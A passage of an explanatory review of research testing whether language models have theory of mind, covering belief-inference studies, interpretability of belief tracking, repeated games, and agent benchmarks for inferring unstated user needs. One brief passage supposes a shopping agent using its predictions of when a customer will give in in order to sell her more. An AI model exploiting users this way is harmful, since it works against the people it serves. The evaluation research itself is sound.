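Muchovej and colleagues expected scores near 100% and concluded that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated. This conclusion fits its inferences about desires in ContainerWorld, which were barely better than random, but it is too strong for MovieWorld, where more than four in five inferences passed. The 2025 account called the same MovieWorld figures "striking agreement", although it reached a similar overall conclusion.

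A perfect score may also have been impossible. In 45 of the 162 desire questions about fruit, Jason crosses the room even though HumanToM predicts that he would use the box whichever fruit he preferred, for example because he believes the box holds both. No preference explains why he crosses the room in these cases, so even a reasoner that followed HumanToM perfectly would fail these questions, unless the scoring left them out.

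### How much this proves about GPT-4o and other models

The experiments, run in November 2024, tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues chose it because it was then regarded as the most advanced widely available model. They expect other language models to behave similarly, since language models have trouble recovering causal models from statistical patterns, but they accept that later models might develop a theory of mind. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on a newer model and published the results. Newer models have improved considerably on conversations like those in *FANTOM*, so the result is best treated as a finding about GPT-4o.

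GPT-4o also had to answer at once, in a fixed format, so the results don't show how it would have answered after reasoning at length. The method works only on models that provide next-word probabilities, which ruled out Claude 3.5, according to the 2025 account. The account also reports that the procedure overestimated the probability of "dislikes", because GPT-4o splits that word into two pieces. The researchers don't think this affected their findings, since it happened in both worlds. However, the overestimate applied only to answers about desires, because the answers about beliefs didn't use the word. A repeat could avoid the problem by asking each question many times and counting the answers.

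The wording of the questions may also have mattered. Bloom and German worried that children would confuse where Sally *will* look with where she *should* look. In the prompts printed in 2025, the fruit question was which container the character "would" take fruit from, while the film question was which screening Alex "should" go to. The prompts also included what was really showing, so some of GPT-4o's 97 extra choices of the later film could have been good advice based on the facts. The MovieWorld pass rates are the same in both versions of the study, so both probably used the same wording.

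The most serious gap is the lack of human results on these measures. Even a perfect reasoner with an abstract theory might answer differently about fruit and films, though the researchers assume the answers would be nearly identical. By Bayes' rule, what an observer infers depends on her priors as well as on her theory of how people act. She may believe that most people like both apples and oranges but that many can't stand romances. If Jason takes fruit from the box and Alex sees the first film, she could reasonably draw different conclusions about their tastes. Different priors might not push the correlation as low as 0.18, but without human results it is hard to know what figure is normal.

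The experiments are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o's immediate answers didn't come from applying one general theory uniformly. They are weaker evidence that it had no causal model at all, because people who have a theory also apply it unevenly.

### Defining the ability by what it does

Some researchers would reject the first step of this argument. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), which argues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken, uses "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, specifically whether an agent can predict other people and, above all, adapt to them. On this view, an agent could predict someone perfectly without any description of her mind, by relying on something that always varies with what she is thinking.

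Suppose a user wants a quiet table whenever she meets clients, and she meets clients only on Thursdays. An agent that books quiet tables on Thursdays will be right every time without representing her reasons. Riemer and colleagues see no practical difference between this agent and one that models what she wants. They argue that a definition should require an internal model only if having one would let agents do things they otherwise couldn't. In reinforcement learning, methods with and without an internal model can express the same range of behaviour.

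That equivalence concerns what each kind of method could do in principle, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular agent has learned the right behaviour for untested situations. If the user moves her client lunches to Tuesday, the agent that relies on Thursdays will book the wrong table, while one that represents her reason might get it right. Muchovej and colleagues care about causal models for much the same reason, because such models would give people more confidence in a system's judgements in unfamiliar situations.

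Someone who defines theory of mind as a capability can answer that testers should test the agent on a Tuesday lunch, and this works for any change the testers think of. But they can't test every change, and what they know about how an agent reaches its answers helps them judge how it will behave in the untested cases.

### Matching the answer or the computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. One is whether a model gives the same answers as people when it infers mental states from behaviour. Another is whether it uses the same computation to reach them. They compare this to multiplication, where a program that looks up every product in a table may give the right answers but hasn't learned to multiply.

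According to Hu and colleagues, "the model has theory of mind" can mean three things, each of which includes the one before:

- The model's answers match people's.
- The model also uses the same computation as people, whatever that is.
- That computation is also a theory of how minds cause behaviour, which the model reverses to infer mental states.

Most favourable studies support the claim about answers, while most unfavourable ones, including Ullman's transparent-bag stories, address the computation, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues nevertheless think evaluation should focus on the computation, because nobody could write a test for every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

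Their list also exposes a weakness in Muchovej and colleagues' first premise. Psychologists disagree about whether people rely on a theory. People might instead imagine being in the other person's place, as Premack and Woodruff suspected Sarah had done, or judge someone's mind directly from visible features of a scene. If people often do either, a definition that requires a causal theory could exclude some ordinary human mindreading. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers have been "shooting in the dark" because the field has never formally defined a machine theory of mind.

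Hu and colleagues also explain how a model can pass a test without reasoning about beliefs, or fail for reasons unrelated to them. In one example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. In another, an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label on a hard drive, which "confusingly" says that the drive contains video files when it contains audio. The word "confusingly" may lead a model to expect that somebody will be confused, and so to answer wrongly.

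They worry particularly about commercial models, because developers can update them after each published failure. Such updates could raise a model's score without giving it the ability being tested, just as adding missed products to a multiplication table would raise its score without enabling it to calculate. They therefore recommend testing open models that nobody changes between tests, adding controls for a task's other demands, and measuring human performance rather than assuming it is perfect. The experiments on fruit and films lack that human comparison.

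### The exchange over Kosinski's study

The same disagreement appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, with Kosinski's false-belief study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. As Hu and colleagues summarise it, he concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the classic tests don't measure it.

Hu and colleagues reject this choice using the mirror test, in which researchers put a red dot on an animal's forehead and see whether it touches the dot after looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children. Similarly, a false-belief test may measure theory of mind in children and something else in a language model.

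In July 2025 the journal published a reply to Kosinski, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025). They start from animal research, where scientists have long tried to rule out simpler explanations before crediting an animal with theory of mind. They argue that language models could pass the tests by recognising patterns, because people with a theory of mind wrote the text and gave the feedback used in training. They also think developers probably trained or engineered newer models to solve these tasks, since performance improved so suddenly.

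The sudden improvement is weak evidence of special training, because newer models also got better at many other things. Pang and colleagues propose checking whether a model attributes false beliefs to characters who have none, as a model trained on false-belief stories should. For instance, a story could have the usual structure but a transparent container. They also ask for tasks whose whole pattern is unfamiliar, not just old tasks with new names and objects.

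By this check, GPT-3.5 looks like a model trained on the classic stories, because it failed Ullman's transparent-bag story. The evidence is less clear for the newer reasoning models, because transparent containers led to errors only in the Sally–Anne plot.

Pang and colleagues say that success on isolated tasks isn't enough to show that a language model has theory of mind. They don't deny that a model could have it, but they ask for a cumulative case built from different kinds of evidence. Kosinski doesn't appear to have published a reply.

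The letter describes how language models represent words as vectors, or lists of numbers, and how patterns among the vectors can mimic the logic of the training text. This doesn't show that models can't track beliefs. As *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out in a discussion of whether models have mental states of their own, a low-level explanation doesn't exclude a higher-level one. A model could track beliefs using vectors, just as a calculator multiplies using transistors, and whether it does depends on what the vectors do.

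### Looking inside the model

Researchers can investigate this directly in models whose internal workings they can inspect. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector and revises that vector through many layers. A process called attention lets the vector for a later word take in information from earlier words.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used very simple stories. For example, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes her container holds (coffee) or what Bob believes it holds ("unknown").

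Prakash and colleagues found that the models solved these stories with a method they call a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half attached to the coat and the other half in the owner's pocket:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and her container. This is the half of the ticket on the coat.
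3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model carries copies of their marks to the end of the text. This is the half in the pocket.
4. It looks back for the place where the marks match, and retrieves the fact that the answer is the second drink.
5. It looks back once more to find the second drink, and answers "coffee".

To test this, the researchers ran the model on a different story, in which the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector from the end of that text into the model while it processed the original story. When they did this in a late layer, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so by that layer the vector contained the word itself.

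Transplanting the vector in a middle layer made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original one. The vector must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. It is hard to see how a simple association between words could produce that result.

Another lookback handles what the characters can see. If a sentence in the story establishes that Bob can observe Carla, the model marks that sentence and uses the mark when it reaches the question. Copying the sentence's vectors from a story where the character can see into one where he can't changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what information this lookback retrieves, because stories with only two characters aren't enough to determine this.

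The main results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Similar mechanisms appeared in two other open models and in tests with stories from BigToM, an existing benchmark. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, so the results explain only its correct answers. The stories also stated who could see whom, and the instructions told the model to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something.

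These findings rule out that the models only matched familiar words in these stories. They don't show that the models had the causal theory that Muchovej and colleagues require. Nobody in the stories wants anything or decides what to do, so the models never have to connect a belief with a desire or an action. Much of the mechanism would also be useful for stories without minds, since a model could use the same kind of lookback to work out which parcel is in which van. The visibility lookback is the part most specific to beliefs, because it changes what the models say a character knows when the only change is in what the character can see.

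Other researchers have used probes, simple programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's vectors. Prakash and colleagues report that Zhu and others used probes in 2024 to read different characters' beliefs, and that altering those representations substantially changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

Evidence that a model uses information about a user matters more than evidence that the information is present. If a probe could tell from a model's vectors that a user dislikes noise, the information would be there, but it might play no part in the model's answer. If changing the part of the vectors that encodes this also changed which table the model recommended, the researchers would know that the model used it. They would still have to find out where the information came from, because the model might have inferred it from her past bookings or guessed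 it from her age.

Hu and colleagues add that these methods can't settle what theory of mind is. Researchers must first decide what to look for, and someone looking for a record of beliefs will set up a different experiment from someone looking for a theory that links beliefs and desires to actions. Inverse planning could provide a more demanding target, because it specifies which quantities a model should represent and how it should combine them. Even then, an agent could accurately represent that a user hates noise and still book her a table beside the band, so the representation is useful to her only if it affects what the agent does.

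## Predicting what someone will do and acting on the prediction

Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone else will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Psychologists seldom need the distinction, because people who can predict what someone will do normally act on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of a language model, so a test made up only of questions may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave.

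They measure the two abilities with different formulas:

- Literal loss = the distance between what the other party did and what the agent predicted.
- Functional regret = the sum, over all rounds, of (the reward for the best response − the reward the agent received).

In their experiments, the distance is the percentage of moves that the agent predicted wrongly. The best response is whatever earns the agent most against this partner, so an agent with zero regret could not have done better. They also calculate the regret the agent would have had if it had always made the best response to its own predictions. If its actual regret is much higher, the agent is failing to act on its predictions.

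### An opponent who always makes the same move

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Anyone who notices that the opponent always plays rock can win every remaining round by playing paper.

Llama-2 70B Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, predicted 92.1% of the opponent's moves correctly. Yet it scored 0.857 points a round less than the best response would have, which is only slightly better than the 1-point gap from choosing at random. If it had acted on its own predictions, the gap would have been 0.119 points. About 8% of those predictions were wrong, and each wrong one would have turned a win into a tie or a loss, lowering the score by about 1.5 points on average.

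The table compares it with two other language models and a simple learning program. The program chooses its moves using a record of what has worked so far, and predicts the opponent's moves by counting what the opponent has done before.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Points lost per round | Points it would have lost by acting on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
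| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Mixing the three moves evenly, as the Llama-2 models did, does not make sense against an opponent who has played rock fifty times. It makes sense against an unfamiliar opponent because it is the safest way to play, since no opponent can exploit it.

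The failure may have little to do with theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues told a later model, Llama-3 70B, what its opponent's next move would be, and it still lost 0.238 points a round. The loss fell to 0.153 when they also told it to maximise its reward, and to 0.103 when they removed the table of payoffs from the prompt as well. Better theory of mind wouldn't help a player who already knows that rock is coming and still doesn't choose paper. Riemer and colleagues think the models had trouble reasoning over a long record of moves. Functional regret therefore depends on several abilities, and a high figure doesn't show which of them is missing.

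By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, a small reasoning model from early 2025, played slightly better than the learning program but predicted the opponent's moves much less accurately, so it evidently didn't base its moves on the predictions it gave when asked. It did worse than the program against an opponent that reacted to its moves in the style of tit-for-tat, losing 0.906 points a round while the program lost 0.224. But in another game, which rewards two players for making the same choice, it did better than the program with both fixed and reactive partners.

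Newer models have long since replaced all of these, but the results still show that either ability can exist without the other.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A similar gap appears in stories. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, used language models to write thousands of two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human reviewers all approved. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

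1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The table shows five models' scores from a later version of the study.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
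| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% suggest that the models were answering from the facts of the story rather than from what Mary knew. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the snake was dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

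Gu and colleagues also tried including a model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompts for the behaviour and judgement questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. It could apparently already use the information but needed a reminder to do so. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, and its judgement score reached only 42.2%.

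The judgement question can be read another way. Someone might call buying mouldy crisps unreasonable because it is a mistake, without believing that Mary knew about the mould. The awareness scores are also less impressive than they look, because the main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" would get full marks. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on this question, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, which looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than better understanding. Matched stories in which Mary has seen the mould would show whether a model's answers depend on what she knows.

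Even the behaviour question tests literal theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it, because the model only predicts what Mary will do. *SimpleToM* therefore shows a gap between two kinds of prediction, and an assistant could fail at either before it has to act.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models lack the ability to apply what they infer or have it but fail to use it. They tested three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Showing it an answered question from a similar story raised that score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score to 14.0%.

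Much of the gap can therefore be closed, at least for predicting behaviour. But Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge it needed. An answered example might just teach the model that the characters in these stories never know what is going on.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% on the same three questions. On *OpenToM*, another set of stories, the three models that Saxena and colleagues tested did at most 8.5 percentage points worse at applying beliefs than at recognising attitudes, and one was slightly better at applying beliefs.

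### Asking and acting on the same task

A tester can directly compare what agents say with what they do by having them carry out a task and then questioning them about it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks set in a simulated house, where agents know different things, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might have to put a bowl on a table and another to confirm that it is there, which the second can do only if it sees the bowl or hears about it from the first. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had full information, so trouble moving around the house shouldn't explain failures.

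Half of the tasks form a hard set. None of the seven models tested completed any hard task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered an average of 45.0% of questions about what other agents knew. On single attempts, Google's Gemini Pro completed 6.7% of the hard tasks and correctly answered 63.3% of these questions.

The program that wrote the hard tasks worked mainly from examples that leading models had already failed to complete, which makes acting look harder than answering. On the standard set, which relied somewhat less on past failures, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of tasks and passed 27.5% of the questions. Gemini Flash also did better at acting than at answering. The hard set is good evidence that models still fail at this kind of coordination, but not that they are generally better at understanding their partners than at acting.

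*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the Sally–Anne test by having agents bring about a belief rather than infer one, for instance by sending Sally out of the room before moving her marble. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants.

Each task also had a version in which the model only answered questions. Of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 passed only the acting version of 74 and only the question version of 62. Acting was therefore no harder for this model than answering questions. But the characters went wherever the agent sent them, and the instructions stated which beliefs to produce, so GPT-5 never had to work out what anyone wanted.

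### Working out how a player reasons

A good score in a game doesn't show how the player chose its moves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how players choose by fitting cognitive models to the choices of 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people. A cognitive model here is a formula that gives the probability of each choice a player could make, based on what has happened so far.

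In the first game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. It pays to work if the employer inspects and to shirk otherwise. Participants played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tracked their choices and also considered how they would react to its own. Sohail and colleagues compared three main formulas:

- **Reinforcement learning:** the player learns only from payoffs. After each round, new value of an action = old value + learning rate × (payoff − old value). The opponent doesn't appear in the formula.
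- **Fictitious play:** the player estimates how often the opponent makes each choice, updates that estimate in the same way, and picks the best response to it.
- **Influence play:** the player does this too, but also allows for how the opponent will react to the player's own last choice.

Suppose Ana plays scissors in rock-paper-scissors and loses to rock. If she learns only from payoffs, scissors becomes less attractive, but she has no reason to prefer paper to rock. If she uses fictitious play, she expects her opponent to play rock more often and switches to paper.

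Suppose she wins several rounds with paper. Under both approaches, she would keep playing it. But if she thinks her opponent is watching for patterns, she will expect scissors next and play rock. One such choice proves little, but over 150 rounds one formula may predict a player's choices much better than the others.

For each formula, Sohail and colleagues found the settings that best matched the players' choices and estimated how well the formula would predict choices it had not been fitted to. They then used the best formula to simulate new games and checked whether the results resembled the real ones.

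On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.545 a round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which is not a significant difference. Influence play was the formula that best fitted the choices of both. GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371, but this rose to 0.556 when it was prompted to predict the employer's choice first. The formula that best fitted GPT-4.1's choices also changed from reinforcement learning to influence play.

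Those labels need some caution. The best formula for GPT-4.1 without the extra prompt was reinforcement learning, but simulations based on it worked in 59% of rounds, whereas the real GPT-4.1, which was barely learning, worked in only about 5%. Influence play reproduced GPT-5's earnings and how often it worked, but not how often it changed its choice. Like inverse planning, this method can only choose among the explanations researchers thought to include.

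Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned much more when it had to predict the employer's choice first, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so better predictions weren't always the reason for better results. Part of the benefit may have come from playing less rigidly, because players who switched more often tended to earn more across the groups.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three kinds of opponent. The simplest followed patterns in its own past moves, and each of the others reasoned one step further than the one before. GPT-5 scored above the human average against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse, while GPT-5 did better. Sohail and colleagues used a cognitive model to estimate how deeply the players reasoned. GPT-5 tended to reason one step further than each opponent, while people clearly did so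 only against the simplest.

This is a large improvement on Llama-2, which failed against an opponent that never changed its move. But the comparison with people wasn't quite fair, because each prompt to GPT-5 listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. The evidence that GPT-5 won *because* it adapted its depth of reasoning is also weaker than the evidence that it won. The analysis of depth left out the 45% of rounds in which no estimate was dominant, and players who adapted correctly more often didn't score significantly higher.

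### Choosing the same word

Users aren't usually trying to outwit their assistants, so cooperative games are a closer comparison. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google (2026) designed a game in which two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy has a profession. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other, and the instructions to both players specify who knows what.

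| Condition | Who knows whose profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| Asymmetric | Only the tailor knows the other's | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a tailor's word, so the tailor has to adapt |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Rocca and colleagues call this the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. They tested 14 models on ten scenarios, with three prompts for each condition, for a total of 1,260 games.

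Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other models, which were much smaller, did so in only 20–30% of asymmetric games. That is still better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. The player who knew more usually made the mistake. The tailor, for example, would choose "fabric" or "stitches" even though the surgeon had no reason to think of tailoring.

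When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most models succeeded in 10–30% of games with that prompt, and almost all failed nearly every time with the others. They tended to choose the word that suited their own profession, as though the other player shared it. An assistant makes a similar mistake if it writes a message that makes sense only to someone who has read the same files. In other games, models correctly described what both players knew but still failed to choose the same word, another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

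The expected answer in this condition is debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player works in medicine and choose "stitches" because it fits them both. If the surgeon reasoned the same way, the two would match, but Rocca and colleagues wouldn't count "stitches" as the expected result. They have no human results yet, so nobody knows whether people would settle on "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning. Its near-perfect scores come from playing with a copy of itself, which presumably favors the same words, and a person and a model may not match so easily.

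### When the payoffs belong to the user

The rules of rock-paper-scissors set what each result is worth. When an agent books a restaurant, the value of the booking depends on how much the user likes the table, and nobody gives the agent that number. Suppose a table in a quiet room is worth 10 points to the user and a table beside the band is worth 4. Booking the table beside the band then has a regret of 6, but the agent can't calculate this without knowing what the user wants.

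Riemer and colleagues suggest using the total reward when the best response is too complicated to work out. This is reasonable in a complex game, where the rules still determine the score, but it doesn't help if the tester doesn't know how much the user values each outcome.

An assistant also needs to know what a user wants, not just predict what she will do. For example, if a user always books late and pays more, the assistant has to decide whether she would welcome an earlier reminder, whereas a player in a game would just choose the best response to her habit.

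Even a good prediction of what she wants doesn't determine the best action, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that everyone in her party can manage stairs. If everyone can, the upstairs room is better by 1 point. If someone can't, booking it would spoil the evening, a loss of 50 points. Booking upstairs has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 points, while booking downstairs has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points. The agent should therefore book downstairs, even though everyone can probably manage the stairs. An agent that acted only on its most likely prediction would book upstairs.

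Players in repeated games also get far more feedback than most users give an assistant. The simple learning program performed well across 100 rounds because it received a score after each one. A user might book six dinners a year and not say when one went badly. If an assistant learned by trial and error, its early mistakes would spoil real dinners, so it needs to make good use of whatever evidence it has before the first booking.

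Users would not always welcome an agent that is skilled against opponents. Riemer and colleagues expect people to want agents that adapt to them when they cooperate, but not agents that exploit them when their interests conflict. A shopping agent that can predict exactly when a customer will give in could use that prediction to save her money or to sell her more, and its score in a competitive game would be the same in either case.

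The method that carries over best from the games is a check on whether a test requires adaptation at all. Riemer and colleagues propose taking the best response to one randomly chosen partner, using it with another, and measuring the average regret. For rock-paper-scissors against opponents who never change their move, this is 1 point a round. In a restaurant booking test, suppose half of the users prefer the quiet room by 6 points and half prefer the band by 6. A booking that suits one randomly chosen user will be wrong for another half the time, so the average regret is 3. If every user prefers the quiet room, the average regret is zero, and an agent can get full marks without learning anything about the users.

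## Tests in which the agent must infer what the user did not say

An agent can pass many of the scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence*, the benchmark by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, by relying on what nearly everyone would want. Other tests from 2026 depend more on the individual user, because the agent must infer what she wants from a plan she has made, her earlier work with it, or her reactions to the tools it chose before.

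### Requests on a simulated phone

Each of the 205 scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence* starts with a short request to an assistant on an iPhone. In one, a user wants to share her colleague's AirPods, with one earbud each, so that they can both listen to a podcast. They will both hear it properly only if the phone plays the same sound in each earbud at about the same volume. She doesn't mention this, but the phone's settings show that mono sound is off and the balance is far to the right. The agent has to meet four criteria:

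1. The colleague's AirPods are connected.
2. Mono sound is on.
3. The balance is near the centre.
4. The podcast is playing through those AirPods. (Turning on mono sound pauses it.)

GPT-5 did all of this in eight steps. Across 11 models, agents turned on mono sound 89% of the time but centred the balance as well only 11% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by following a text file that lists apps and settings, their current state, and what each possible action does. When Sirdeshmukh and Wetter repeated the same actions, Claude gave exactly the same result 93% of the time. The agent sees the request and a description of what it can operate, but it has to look up the current settings itself. It takes one action at a time, up to 50, and can't ask the user anything. GPT-5.2 then checks the agent's actions and the final state of the phone against the criteria.

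The scenarios fall into four categories:

| Category | Scenarios | Example request | What the agent should work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on live captions on a phone set to Swahili | Captions don't support Swahili, so use British English without changing the phone's language |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Archive old documents | Leave out files awaiting legal review |
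| Privacy and security | 46 | Send a youth team's roster to a tournament organiser | Leave out the children's home addresses |
| Accessibility | 33 | Share a pair of AirPods | Turn on mono sound and centre the balance |

Even if two expert reviewers approve a scenario, it may not test inference. Agents missed the switch to British English in 88% of the relevant scenarios, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that these scenarios may test knowledge of iPhones more than reasoning about the user.

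The best of the 16 models in the original study, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios. On the leaderboard that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter keep online, dated March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 53.2%. Two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored lower, at 45.9% and 43.9%. Each of these scores has a margin of error of almost seven points, so the order could easily be different in another set of scenarios. DeepSeek R1 scored 22.4% in the original study and 34.6% on the leaderboard, which is another reason not to give small differences much weight. The leaderboard leaves out the current leading models.

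Many failures happened because agents didn't look around before acting. In one scenario, a user wants captions for a lecture whose sound is playing through an Apple TV in the lecture room. The Apple TV has its own caption settings, but most agents turned on captions in the phone's settings. A single check would have shown them where the sound was playing. GPT-5 took an average of 5.6 steps per scenario and passed 44.9% of scenarios, while its successor GPT-5.1 took 3.6 steps and passed 20.5%. Looking around isn't enough on its own, since Gemini 3 Flash took more steps than either and passed only 30.2%. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably help, and it slightly lowered GPT-5's score.

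### What a 48% pass rate means

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected scenarios for difficulty in two stages, so their results don't show that GPT-5.2-pro mishandles half of what people ask it to do on a phone. First, a language model wrote a scenario and a leading model attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the writing model made the scenario harder and tried again, until the leading model failed or the writing model ran out of attempts. People then revised and reviewed the scenarios, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only those that at least one leading model failed, with a score of 70% or less, and at least one other passed completely.

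Such a filter is reasonable, because a scenario that every model passes can't distinguish between them, and one that they all fail may be unfair. But it also removes everything that leading models do reliably. Suppose they all handle the same 900 of 1,000 everyday requests correctly. The filter would discard those 900, and an agent that passed 48 of the remaining 100 would score 48%, even though it had handled 948 of the original 1,000. Nobody knows what proportion of real requests the filter would discard, because the scenarios didn't come from a sample of them.

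The scoring also lowers the pass rate, because an agent must meet every criterion to pass. If a scenario has four criteria and an agent has an independent 83% chance of meeting each one, it will pass only about 47% of the time (0.83⁴). An agent could meet most of the criteria and still have a pass rate close to GPT-5.2-pro's.

GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. If its successes had been independent, it would have passed only about 28% of scenarios with four criteria. It passed almost half of all scenarios because its mistakes tended to occur in the same scenarios. In the scenarios it failed, it met a little under half of the criteria on average.

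Which score is more informative depends on the request. An agent that checks three files for backups and then deletes a fourth that has none should fail, whereas an off-centre balance is only a nuisance. Partial credit is also too generous because some criteria restate the request, such as connecting the AirPods. Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model, passed 4.9% of scenarios but met an average of 37.8% of the criteria.

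### A question that may mean more than it asks

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell users what they really want to know when they ask something else. Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. The test has 100 such questions, set in a simulated town with five residents. The agent can see where people are and what they are doing, but it needs tools to find out whether they are busy, what mood they are in, or what they privately intend to do. The researchers wrote the questions and decided what each user wanted to know. GPT-4o mini scored how well each answer covered that need, from 0 to 1.

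Their system has a language model estimate how far the user's real need differs from the literal question. The larger the difference, the more facts the agent may look up. The system scored 0.804, compared with 0.733 for an ordinary agent with the same tools and 0.223 for one that answered only from what was visible. The largest gain was on questions about whether someone was available. On questions about residents' private plans, the system did worse than the ordinary agent, partly because it looked up one person when it should have checked everyone.

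Human raters saw no clear advantage over the ordinary agent and rated the system significantly lower for factual accuracy. Its answers were nearly twice as long. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their score rewards covering the hidden need but does not penalise unsupported statements.

A more basic problem is that the agent has no evidence of why this user is asking. The hidden facts are all about Lin Wei, and none show whether the user wants to chat or just return a book. The designers' answer is a reasonable guess about what most people would want. Even the type of need behind a question can be hard to identify. When two annotators sorted 25 of the questions by type of need, they agreed on only 17. "Does Zhang Hao look busy?", for example, could be about his schedule or his mood.

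### Finding the goals behind a plan

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, avoided having to guess what users want by generating their goals with a computer. They used five kinds of planning puzzle, including one in which a robot stacks blocks. They made each puzzle as follows:

1. The program gives the human two to six goals. For example, she may want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand.
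2. It tells the robot only some of these, such as putting block 5 on block 1.
3. It gives the human some false beliefs about where things are at the start.
4. It finds the shortest plan that would achieve all her goals if those beliefs were true.

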